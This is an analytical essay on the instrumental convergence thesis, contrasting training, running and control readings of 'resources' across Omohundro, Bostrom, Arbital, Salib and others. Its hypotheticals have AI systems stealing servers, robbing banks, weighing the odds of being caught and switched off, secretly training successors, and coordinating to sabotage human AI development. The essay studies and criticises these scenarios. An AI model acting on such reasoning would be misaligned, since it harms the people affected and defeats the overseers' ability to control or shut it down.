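# What "resources" means in the claim that a superintelligent AI would acquire resources

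## The claim and three ways to read it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable artificial agents with very different aims have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early case for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its best-known wording in 2012. It has since become a leading reason to think that a very capable AI could be dangerous even if nobody built it to do harm.

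The short form of the claim is that a superintelligent AI must acquire resources. Both "must" and "resources" are ambiguous. "Resources" could mean computing power for training a better AI, or machines for the AI to run on, or energy, land, money and human labour. An argument that works for one of these meanings may fail for another.

### An AI that computes pi

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes an AI that values only calculating the decimals of pi, a task that never ends. He concludes that even this seemingly harmless goal, which has nothing to do with people, money or territory, would in many situations give the AI a reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. If the AI came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more decimals than cooperating with it, it would stop cooperating.

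Actual pi calculations illustrate the first step of this argument. The record is 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The team at StorageReview, the technology publication that ran the calculation, measured its electricity use at about 4,305 kilowatt-hours, which costs $517 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Peak disk use was about 1.43 pebibytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes, based on figures in TechRadar's *Anyone for a slice of record pi*. Calculating many more digits takes more disk space and electricity, so an agent that wants as many digits as possible can use as much of both as it can get.

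StorageReview estimates that the previous record, 300 trillion digits, took 33,600 kilowatt-hours, nearly eight times the energy of the newer record for fewer digits. The newer record came from better engineering on less hardware. So a pi-computing AI could also compute more digits by using its hardware and energy more efficiently, and it might well start there. But it would still have a reason to acquire more, because even with the most efficient program it can find, it can compute more digits with a room full of servers than with one.

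### The terms

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For the pi AI, digits are the final goal and disk space is an instrumental one. If disk space stopped helping, the AI would stop pursuing it. "Want" here means that the system picks its actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal, whether or not it has feelings.

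This also means that the AI needs no built-in desire for hardware. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they had an urge to buy tickets. But an agent does need to understand that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more hardware, or to have learned from experience that extra hardware helps. The software that set the pi record has neither that understanding nor that experience, so it will never try to acquire a second server.

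A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at planning and at working out how to achieve a goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this narrow sense, which leaves out wisdom and kindness and so allows for a superintelligence that cares only about pi. He defends this possibility as the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

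Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He calls this instrumental convergence. If he is right, somebody who knew nothing about an AI's final goals could still guess some of what it would do. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes the idea in much the same terms in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and includes resources among the standard examples, along with staying in existence and keeping one's goals intact.

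### Training a model and running it

Two of the three readings of "resources" depend on the distinction between training an AI model and running it. A present-day model is a very large file of numbers, together with a program that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. Computers try the model on an enormous quantity of examples or tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. For the largest models this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the computation used is called training compute. After training, the developer can run the model by loading it onto chips and putting it to work. Each answer takes further computation, called running compute or inference compute, and running more copies at the same time takes more hardware. Extra chips at this stage allow faster answers, more copies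 or longer work on each problem, which can produce better answers, but running a model does not normally change its numbers.

### Three readings of "resources"

On the training reading, resources are compute for making the system or its successor more capable. The pi AI would acquire chips, electricity and data, and use them to build a better AI. This would produce more digits only indirectly, because the successor would still have to find something like a faster algorithm or a better way of storing intermediate results. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript of a 2008 lecture, explains that self-improvement could still be worthwhile because a system that improves its own software or hardware performs better forever after. Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss this kind of self-improvement separately from acquiring resources, which is one reason to be careful about treating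 them as the same thing.

The running reading is simpler. The AI stays as it is and gets more hardware to run on. For pi, this would mean more servers, and then a cloud account with no spending limit. Some of the machines would compute digits, and others would run the AI itself, so that it could plan faster or work as several copies at once. This reading is the closest of the three to what people who try to set pi records already do.

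On the control reading, resources are anything that gives an agent control over the physical and social world, such as matter, energy, money, institutions and people. A server depends on mines, chip factories, power stations and technicians, and the pi AI would acquire those too. Omohundro's and Bostrom's own lists of resources are at least this broad, with entries such as matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work).

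In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) shifts from the running reading to the control reading within a few lines of one example. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting both, and because nothing in its goal counts against crime, it breaks into computers and robs banks.

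The readings are easy to confuse because the categories overlap in practice. Every chip is made of matter and runs on energy, and an AI that kept adding servers would eventually reach the limits of a power grid. Lists of resources also tend to group the categories together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts computation in the same sentence as money and human cooperation. The readings still differ in an important way, because an AI can rent a thousand servers for an afternoon while controlling only the account it uses to rent them.

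### Becoming superintelligent and wanting more

People often confuse two claims about resources and superintelligence. One is that a system needs a great deal of resources, especially training compute, to become superintelligent. The other is that an already superintelligent system would want more resources.

The claim about becoming superintelligent concerns engineering. It could be true even if the system never wanted anything, because the company building it would acquire the resources. The claim about wanting more concerns the reasoning of an agent that already exists. Neither claim implies the other. If a programmer found a way to get superintelligence out of a single server, the first claim would be false, but a pi AI on that server would have the same reason as before to want another server. If superintelligence instead required a data centre the size of a town, the finished system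 still might not seek a second one.

Under the convergence thesis, the claim is that a superintelligent AI would want more resources. Bostrom's main case is a hypothetical agent that already reasons far better than any human, and he asks what it would have reason to do.

An intermediate case helps explain the confusion, since an AI that can plan but is not yet superintelligent might seek compute to become so. According to Arbital, a general AI that chooses its actions by their consequences and understands its situation well enough would by default want to become superintelligent. This is a claim about what an agent would want, so it belongs with the convergence thesis, on the training reading. But it also depends on the engineering claim, because the system would have no reason to collect compute for this purpose if more compute did not make it more capable.

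### How strong the claim is

"Must" overstates what the original sources argue. In his formal statement, Bostrom claims only that "many" intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue certain intermediate goals, and his conclusion about the pi AI applies "in many situations". His abstract makes a stronger claim, that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediate ones, but this still doesn't cover every agent or every goal.

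Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, comes closer to "must". He writes that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, but he defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions "perverse" goals to which the drives do not apply, such as the goal of turning oneself off. An AI with only that goal would have little use for more resources. However, he thinks such goals hardly matter for real systems.

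Arbital, the most explicit of these sources, says that a convergence claim is about the default or the majority of cases and has exceptions. An agent would probably take only the minimum it needed if its goals could be met with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and if its design also penalised large effects on the world. Somebody would have to build that agent on purpose, though, and a failed attempt would lead back to the default. The claim is therefore weaker than "must", but it is hardly reassuring, because the default is also what happens if nobody tries to avoid it.

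Restatements of the claim tend to lose its qualifications. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, says that convergent goals appear "regardless of final objectives", though the same passage repeats Omohundro's proviso about counteracting them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) first says that AIs are "likely to adopt" such subgoals, then concludes that a superintelligence "will also seek resources".

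*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by contrast, concludes only that resources can have instrumental value for some objectives in some environments. If an agent gains extra options without giving anything up, and everything else stays the same, the best result it can reach cannot get worse, though it may not get better. Real acquisition never fully meets these conditions, because it takes time and other people respond to it. If an AI computing digits of pi stole a server, for example, the owner might switch the AI off, and it would compute no more digits.

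An agent can find something useful without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's statement into the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, accepts that money would help with many of his own goals. But that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that even the second claim is too weak to support fears of catastrophe, because those fears depend on the stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

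Thorstad's bank example doesn't apply to the pi AI, which by stipulation cares only about digits. This is a limit of the pi example more than a reply to Thorstad. The pi example shows what would follow from a perfectly single-minded goal, but not whether anyone will build, or accidentally train, a system with such a goal.

### Why the meaning matters

Suppose the pi AI tries to get a larger server allocation. It might ask for one, overrun its budget or, at worst, break into other people's machines, as Omohundro's chess robot does. These problems are real but familiar. Server owners can meter usage, cap each program's share and cut off any program that exceeds it. If they fail, the damage is a large bill or a security breach.

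If the AI wanted the planet's energy supply, it would be competing with everyone alive, since people depend on that supply for food, heat and light. The result could be fatal even if the AI bore them no ill will. A spending cap would not stop an AI that was trying to take over the power stations.

The training reading raises a different worry, that an AI could divert compute to build a more capable successor that nobody had tested or agreed to run. This could be dangerous even if the amount of compute was too modest for anyone to miss.

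The readings also differ in what counts as evidence for them. An AI agent that asks for more processor time during a long task gives some support to the running reading. It gives very little support to the idea that the same agent would want a power station, because an agent can ask for processor time for a task that will end, from an owner who can refuse, and accept the refusal. Someone who argues that AI systems already seek resources, and that a superintelligent one would therefore take the planet's, is using "resources" in two senses and needs a further argument to connect them.

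## What Omohundro and Bostrom count as a resource

Omohundro and Bostrom both start from physics, by asking what any activity uses up. They discuss computers later, as one of the things an agent could make. Omohundro turns to money after that, and Bostrom hardly mentions it.

### Omohundro's four basic resources

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, names four basic physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy. He argues that everything an agent does, including computing, requires them. Calculating pi, for example, takes up floor space, goes on for months, needs silicon and metal, and turns electricity into heat. He keeps the same list in his 2008 paper and adds, in a passage that Arbital quotes, that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources".

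Omohundro needs the list of resources before he discusses acquisition, because he uses it to explain what is wrong with being irrational. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up anywhere better by its own standards. Omohundro calls this a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities. According to a theorem from economics, an agent with no vulnerabilities must act to maximise expected utility. For each action, it scores the possible outcomes by how much it wants them, weights each score by how likely the action is to lead to that outcome, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

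Omohundro then adapts an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code. He says a rational AI is a device for converting resources into expected utility. This makes the definition of a resource very broad, since it covers anything the AI can convert in this way. An agent can get more expected utility by using its resources more efficiently, by not losing them, by acquiring more of them, or by finding new ways to turn them into something it values. Omohundro calls these tendencies the efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity drives. All four concern resources, but only the acquisition drive is about getting more of them.

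Time is an odd item on the list because an agent can't take it from others. When Omohundro describes the acquisition drive in the same talk, he mentions matter, free energy and space, but not time. He returns to time indirectly in the 2013 excerpt, where he says that an agent will prefer to acquire things quickly because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them first. So an agent can get more out of time by starting early, and presumably also by lasting longer or thinking faster.

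Computing power is missing from the list because an agent makes it out of the other things. In a talk from November 2007, Omohundro estimates how much computing a given amount of energy could support, using the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a molecular-scale mechanical computer. It would do about a billion operations per second in a cube 400 nanometres wide and use about 60 nanowatts. A kilowatt, which is what a small electric heater uses, would run some ten billion of these. They would fit into a cubic millimetre, or a sugar cube with room for the heat to escape. The computer existed only on paper, though Omohundro considered the design conservative. If anything like it is possible, an AI with good enough technology that wanted more computing power would run short of energy long before it ran short of room for computers, so it would fairly soon want more energy.

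### What the chess robot acquires

Omohundro's chess robot seeks computing power and money, neither of which is one of the four basic resources. Computing power is at least made from them, and by 2013 Omohundro was listing "physical and computational resources" together as the things most goals require.

Money, unlike energy, is useful to an agent only in a society with owners and prices. A chess robot alone on a desert island could still use a faster processor, but it would have no use for a banknote. Money helps the robot only if other people will accept it in exchange for chess books and lessons. Even in such a society, an agent has no reason to acquire money if it can take what it wants without paying.

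The 2013 excerpt also describes agents acquiring information by trading for it, spying, breaking into systems or building better sensors. Information fits awkwardly with the other resources because an agent could acquire a vast amount of it and leave everybody else with as much as they had before, though they might object to the spying. Electricity that the robot takes is no longer available to its owner, but somebody whose chess database is copied still has the database.

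In the excerpt, Omohundro mostly describes people as owners of resources. Where somebody else already holds what a system needs, he expects the system to go after it "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He does not list people themselves as a resource, but a robot that hires a tutor is buying human labour, and one that dominates an owner controls the person as well as the property.

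Omohundro (2008) treats self-improvement, in which a system alters its own software or physical structure, as a separate drive from resource acquisition. In 2016 he again separated them, giving one sentence each to getting more resources, making copies of yourself and improving your algorithms. The drives do reinforce each other, since an agent that wants copies of itself also wants hardware to run them on. In the 2013 excerpt, he predicts that systems will improve themselves as they acquire more resources. That is the closest he comes to the training reading, and he was writing before enormous training runs became the usual way to make an AI more capable.

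### The resource balance principle

An agent also has to decide how to divide its resources. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, the best division of a resource is one where a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every part of the system. His example is the human body, in which the heart and lungs compete for room. If making the heart slightly bigger would help more than making the lungs slightly smaller would hurt, the heart should grow at the lungs' expense until the two effects are equal. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) calls the principle universal and applies it to the split between memory and processing, the choice of which memories to keep, and the choice of which concepts should have their own word.

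Suppose the chess robot has ten identical chips. It uses seven to look ahead through possible moves and three to study opponents' old games. The seventh look-ahead chip adds only 1 win per hundred games, because the robot already finds most of the good moves with the other six. A fourth study chip would add 4 wins, so the robot moves one chip from look-ahead to study and gains 3 wins overall. If the sixth look-ahead chip adds 2 wins and a fifth study chip would also add 2, moving another chip would gain nothing, so the robot stops.

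We can also use these numbers to work out the value of an eleventh chip. The robot would use it for study and win 2 more games per hundred, so it has a reason to get the chip if that means giving up fewer than 2 wins. If a twelfth chip would add only 1 win wherever the robot put it, the robot would have a reason to get it only if that meant giving up less than 1 win.

The same reasoning applies to the balance between resources. An AI with a warehouse full of chips and no electricity would value a power line highly and another chip not at all. So even an agent that always has a use for more resources wants only more of whichever ones are limiting it at the time, which might be processor time this month and electricity the next. This makes it risky to infer from what an agent seeks in one situation what it would seek in another.

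### Bostrom's list

Bostrom devotes a section to resource acquisition but says little about what a resource is. He mentions in passing that the basic resources are "time, space, and matter, and other forms of free energy", the same four that Omohundro lists. This wording implies that matter is itself a form of free energy, presumably because a sufficiently advanced technology could get usable energy out of it.

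Bostrom's section on resources is mostly about what they are for. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no social world to compete in would stop at some modest level, such as enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual reality. That idea comes from a comparison with people, who usually want far more than they need to stay alive, partly for comfort but largely for status, mates, friends and influence. Such a superintelligence would have none of these social reasons to acquire more.

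One of Bostrom's reasons is that the value of a resource depends on what its owner has the technology to do with it. Crude oil was worth little to people without engines. Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could use basic resources for almost any purpose. It could build things, run itself faster or for longer, and back up and defend its systems. It could also create further minds and whole civilisations, physical or simulated. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. His other reason is that acquiring resources gets easier as technology improves, which leads him to discuss space probes and unlimited acquisition.

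I think the objection to a natural stopping point is good, because a mind that runs on computers can always run another copy of itself, whereas a person can eat only so much. Of the listed uses, extra speed, backups and defences would help an agent with nearly any long-term goal, including the pi AI, but new civilisations would help only an agent that cares about civilisations or has some job for them to do. That example shows that some goals take a lot of resources, not that most goals would lead an agent to acquire the same resources.

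Bostrom also separates resources from technology and cognitive enhancement, a distinction that later discussions tend to blur. By technological perfection he means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs, which would include a better algorithm that lets an AI think faster on the hardware it already has. Better reasoning belongs under cognitive enhancement, and so does information, which Omohundro had counted as a resource. For the pi AI, another server would be a resource, a faster formula for pi would be technology, and better judgement about which formulas to try would be cognitive enhancement. Compute for training a smarter successor involves both resources and cognitive enhancement, because an agent would acquire the compute to enhance cognition, but Bostrom doesn't include making the AI smarter in his list of uses for resources.

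Bostrom also leaves out money, except in his remarks about people. This makes sense because his main case is an agent that doesn't need to pay anyone. He calls it a singleton, meaning that it has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world.

### Which readings the lists cover

The two authors agree on the physical basics and differ on nearly everything social.

| | Omohundro | Bostrom |
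|---|---|---|
| Basic physical resources | Space, time, matter, free energy | The same four |
| Things made from them | Computing power, sensors, fusion reactors, spacecraft | Computers, backup systems, defences, space probes |
| Social means | Money, and the tutors it pays for | None for the AI; wealth and influence only for humans |
| Information | Something to acquire, like other resources | Part of cognitive enhancement |

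Omohundro and Bostrom both cover the running reading, since they expect an agent to want more computing for itself. Omohundro also covers most of the control reading, including money and ways of getting things from people. Bostrom covers only the physical part of the control reading, though on a far larger scale than crimes such as bank robbery. Neither puts the training reading under resources. Arbital, which draws on both authors, also has separate entries for controlling matter and energy, for acquiring computing resources for thought, and for improving cognitive processes.

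Someone who cites Omohundro or Bostrom for the claim that an AI would seize compute to train a successor needs to combine two of their arguments, one that an AI would want to be smarter and one that it would want resources. The combined argument may well be sound, assuming the engineering claim that more compute makes a system smarter.

### The argument in steps

In his 2016 post, Omohundro argues in one sentence that an agent that wants to play good chess, and would play better with more resources, should try to acquire them. This is brief and persuasive, but it omits what the agent would have to give up to get the resources and whether there is a better way to improve at chess. A fuller version follows, where R is whichever resource is in question.

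1. For most final goals, having more of R improves an agent's prospects of achieving the goal.
2. The agent can get more of R for less than it is worth to the agent.
3. No strategy that does without acquiring R works better.
4. The agent can see this and act on it.
5. So the agent pursues R.

This conclusion doesn't yet say that anything bad will happen. For that, the argument needs a further step:

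6. Getting R conflicts with human interests.

"Most final goals" in step 1 needs a way of counting goals, and Arbital sketches one. It considers every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, and keeps those that could serve as workable scoring rules for outcomes. A strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of these rules, the best plan anyone could find involves that strategy. Nobody has carried out this count. Arbital relies on intuition to judge whether a strategy would meet the 90 per cent threshold, which it calls arbitrary. "Most" here refers to possible goals, so the claim could be true of those and false of the goals that developers actually give their systems.

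Bostrom limits step 2. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that acquisition isn't worth the effort, and so may agents that compete with others of similar power. Punishment can also deter an agent. In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro says that even an agent with no moral sense will behave if society reliably punishes it by more than it hopes to gain.

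Suppose the pi AI expects to compute 300 trillion more digits on the server it has. If it steals a second server, it will compute 400 trillion, unless the owner catches it and switches it off, in which case it will compute none. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, stealing gives it an expected 267 trillion digits, fewer than it would compute without stealing. With a one-in-five chance, the expected number is 320 trillion, so stealing is the better choice. The two options are equal when the chance is one in four. A superintelligence would presumably be good at not getting caught, and Omohundro doubts that ordinary humans could control such systems. He expects that we would need other AIs to do it.

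**Alternatives.** People often defend step 3 with evidence that supports only the two steps before it. Showing that an AI would achieve more with R than by doing nothing doesn't show that it would go after R, because R also has to be part of the best plan available. Arbital illustrates the mistake with a plane ticket to San Francisco. If you want to be there badly enough, paying $20,000 for a ticket beats staying at home, but that is no reason to expect you to buy it when somebody else sells one for $400.

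According to Arbital, "acquire resources" passes this test because it is so general. Its example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. This AI could make 10^55 paperclips from the matter and energy within its reach, and a plan that acquires nothing further is very unlikely to produce more than that. Arbital also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule of energy it can get: for each plan it could follow, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. The goals of making paperclips or diamonds plausibly meet this condition. So does the goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, if the agent can always use another star's worth of energy to make it slightly more certain that the button stays pressed.

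The comparison is a little too easy, though. Arbital sets "gather more resources later" against "never gather any more resources later", and the first option covers everything from one memory stick to a galaxy, so we should expect it to be the better option. Narrower strategies are harder to defend, as Arbital recognises, since "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes" probably isn't the best plan for an agent with a superintelligence's options. Acquiring compute for training lies somewhere in between, because an AI that wants to be more capable might do better by finding a cleverer algorithm or asking an expert. So it could be true that nearly every agent would acquire something, even if there is no particular thing that nearly all of them would acquire. An argument that establishes step 3 for "resources" in general therefore doesn't establish it for chips or money.

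Bostrom expects step 4 to become more likely as agents become more intelligent, since a smarter agent is better at recognising what would help it. An agent that reaches step 5 pursues R only where R still helps, rather than following a rule to grab things. Arbital gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, which wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

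**Conflict.** Step 6 doesn't follow from the others, because an AI can also get resources peacefully. Omohundro's list of methods starts with trade. In his 2007 Singularity Summit talk, he describes how a weak system could make robbery pointless. It scrambles its store of free energy so that only its own key can unscramble it, and destroys the key if a stronger system attacks. The stronger system then gains nothing by force and has a reason to trade. Bostrom likewise allows that people might arrange things so that an AI's best way to get what it wants is to promote human welfare. But like the pi AI, it would cooperate only as long as that worked best.

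The plane-ticket test also applies to cooperation. Arbital notes that trading with humans might get an AI more paperclips than doing nothing, but fewer than turning the humans into paperclip machinery. Cooperation is safe to rely on only if the AI rates it above its best alternative. Arbital's calculation assumes a superintelligence that nobody opposes at the start, and such an agent would probably do better by not cooperating. An AI that people could still catch and switch off would face risks more like those the pi AI faces with its stolen server.

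## Compute for training a more capable system

On the training reading, R in the numbered argument is compute for making an AI, or its successor, more capable. An AI would have an obvious reason to become more capable. It's harder to show that the benefits of training outweigh its drawbacks (step 2) and that no other method works better (step 3). One drawback is the risk that the new system will have different goals from the old one.

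### From compute to capability

With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, show it more examples, or let it attempt more tasks. Each of these tends to reduce the model's errors, but with diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute removes a fifth of the remaining errors. A model that gets 100 questions wrong on a test would then get 80 wrong with ten times the compute and 64 wrong with a hundred times. These numbers are invented, but in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in language models.

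In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports that, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, with almost no guidance. The system did this without further help. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried various changes, apparently with some success. The result was still far worse than the system that had made it, which didn't surprise Conitzer given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. As he says, this shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps in building another AI, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas.

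In recursive self-improvement, an AI would build a better AI, which would then build a still better one. Omohundro uses "self-improvement" to mean a system editing its own software or hardware, not a training run. Bostrom does not specify how an agent would enhance its cognition.

A programmer can speed up one routine and leave the rest of the program alone, but training changes a model's numbers throughout or produces a whole new set. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the resulting system will pursue. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to study itself closely and spell out its goals before changing anything, so that future versions would keep to them. An AI whose goals are spread across billions of numbers would find that much harder.

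### When more intelligence helps

Bostrom argues that many kinds of agent have a reason to want cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He spends longer on the exceptions than on this argument.

An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. Thinking also takes time, effort, storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Some agents might have goals that involve not knowing certain things.

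An agent also doesn't need to fix every flaw in its reasoning. If its probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, has little reason to use resources to correct them.

An agent may also be limited by something other than intelligence. Conitzer quotes a 2026 post in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An AI that wanted to know this would have to wait. So step 1, that R would help with most final goals, is plausible for intelligence in general, but we can infer little from it about how much an agent would give up for more intelligence.

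Bostrom thinks becoming more capable could be enormously valuable to an agent in one special case, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it preferred, including whatever resources in space it could reach. An AI that wanted exactly a million digits of pi would not meet the first condition. One that wanted as many digits as possible would, but it would not meet the second if a rival were already superintelligent.

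### What a successor is worth

Suppose the pi AI expects to compute 300 trillion more digits if it makes no changes. It could instead use its servers to train a smarter successor. If the successor also cares only about digits of pi, it will compute 500 trillion, even allowing for the time lost to training. If it cares about something else, it will take the servers for its own purposes and compute no more digits.

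Training is then worthwhile only if the chance that the successor shares the goal is above 60 per cent. The expected total is 400 trillion at 80 per cent and 250 trillion at 50 per cent, compared with 300 trillion from carrying on.

The threshold depends heavily on how many digits the successor could compute. If a successor with the right goal could compute 30,000 trillion digits, the pi AI should train it even if the chance of success were only slightly above 1 per cent. This assumes that the AI values a hundred times as many digits a hundred times as much, which is true of the pi AI by stipulation but needn't be true of others. An AI that cared less and less about each extra digit would need a higher chance of success.

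An AI also has more reason to gamble on training a successor when it has little to lose. For example, if its developer is going to switch it off after it computes another 50 trillion digits, a 10 per cent chance of a successor that would compute 500 trillion gives the same expected number of digits as carrying on.

Waiting may be better than either choice. Suppose the chance of success is 60 per cent now, but a year's work on passing on the goal would raise it to 90 per cent and lose 10 trillion digits. The expected total would then be 441 trillion, compared with 300 trillion from training immediately. An AI with time to spare would delay, but it might not if it expected a rival to train a more capable system first.

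### Passing on the goal

Bostrom argues that software agents, which can copy themselves and move between machines, need not care much about preserving a particular copy, but they do have reason to preserve their final goals. The pi AI could therefore hand over its servers to a successor, provided the successor was as committed to computing digits of pi.

Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI couldn't count on benefiting from training a more capable system. He applies the usual argument for why advanced AI threatens humans to an AI deciding whether to build a more advanced one. A more capable system with different goals would compete with its creator for resources, and could win, whether the creator was a person or a machine.

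The obvious solution is to give the successor the same goal, but an AI may not be able to write its goal down. It could instead train the successor with its own objective function, the rule that scored its behaviour in training. This would be a mistake if the AI had learned a goal other than the one the rule rewarded, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Salib imagines an AI rewarded in training for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. It uses the same scoring rule to train a successor, which finds that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher, but this is a disaster for the first AI, which values bending. The first AI can't solve the problem by forbidding new methods, because it wanted a more capable successor in order to find them.

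An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which Salib describes, shows how training can produce an unintended goal. They trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual environment with fewer keys than chests, and it learned to collect every key it could. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. This is evidence that the problem exists, but the system was simple and wasn't trying to preserve anything. A superintelligence training a successor would know about the problem and could test for it.

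The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes formal results showing that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions, as well as formal research on how an agent might justify trusting a successor it can't fully simulate. How to apply this work to systems built on language models, through a long series of updates, remains an open question.

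### Whether an AI would hold back

Omohundro expected systems to be careful about improving themselves because a change that subtly altered their goals could, by their current standards, ruin their whole future. Salib concludes that many of them wouldn't improve themselves at all until they had solved this problem. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument.

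Salib argues that whether an AI holds off on improving itself depends on when it gains three abilities: self-improvement, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. An AI that can already align a successor has no reason to wait, and one that can build a successor but sees no risk won't wait either. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a while around human level if the decision were left to the AIs.

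The order looks about right so far. When Salib wrote the first version of his paper in May 2023, language models could explain the risk but weren't very good at AI research. According to Turing Post, an AI newsletter, OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it has a system that can carry out clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He also warned of continued rapid gains, so there is no plateau yet. This doesn't refute Salib, because people still direct the work, but it suggests that the AIs' preferences may not matter much.

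*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything. An AI might learn to understand and edit its own weights, or build a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. Either could remove Salib's obstacle by letting the AI avoid the kind of training he worries about, but only if the AI is already very good at a problem that humans haven't solved.

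*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a more gradual route, in which each generation of AI would have to align only a slightly more capable successor, which could then align the next. AIs might also find it easier than people do to interpret another AI's thinking. The post presents this as a way to get AIs that humans can trust, but an AI with its own goals could use the same method.

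Small steps help less if the errors add up. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on the goal, and a lost goal never comes back, the goal has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations. The process works only if each step is much more reliable than that, or if later generations catch earlier mistakes. The survey on recursive self-improvement cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which alignment-related results shifted over a limited number of updates, so drift is also a practical concern.

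Competition gives an AI another reason to build a successor. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, makes an argument close to Salib's and addresses it largely to future AI systems. He says they wouldn't really be improving themselves, because the company would discard each model once it had a better one. But commenters on his piece point out that an AI might reason, as companies do, that if it refuses, somebody else's AI will build the successor anyway. That would put it in the position of the pi AI with only 50 trillion digits left, for which even poor odds may be good enough.

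Another commenter recalls a tabletop exercise (people acting out a possible future) in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. This shows that people find Salib's reasoning natural when they imagine being the AI, but it's not much evidence about what an AI would do.

Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than humans, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. The AIs could then try to stop people from building more advanced systems, for example by corrupting data or damaging hardware. An AI that declined to train a successor might therefore still want control over training compute, to keep others from using it.

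I think Salib has shown that the usual argument for self-improvement is incomplete, because it needs the premise that the AI can pass on its goals well enough to make the risk worth taking. He hasn't shown that most AIs would refuse to improve themselves, since that depends on the odds of success, the potential gain and the alternatives. The difficulty of passing on goals also protects people only until an AI learns to do it reliably, and the goals it then passes on could be terrible for humans.

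### Better algorithms

An AI can also become more capable through better algorithms. Suppose it has 1,000 chips for 100 days and finds a training method that needs half as much computation for the same result. It can train the system it had planned in 50 days, or use the full 100 days for a run that would previously have needed 2,000 chips. Conitzer suggests that a few important improvements like this might be enough for an AI to train a larger and more powerful model than itself.

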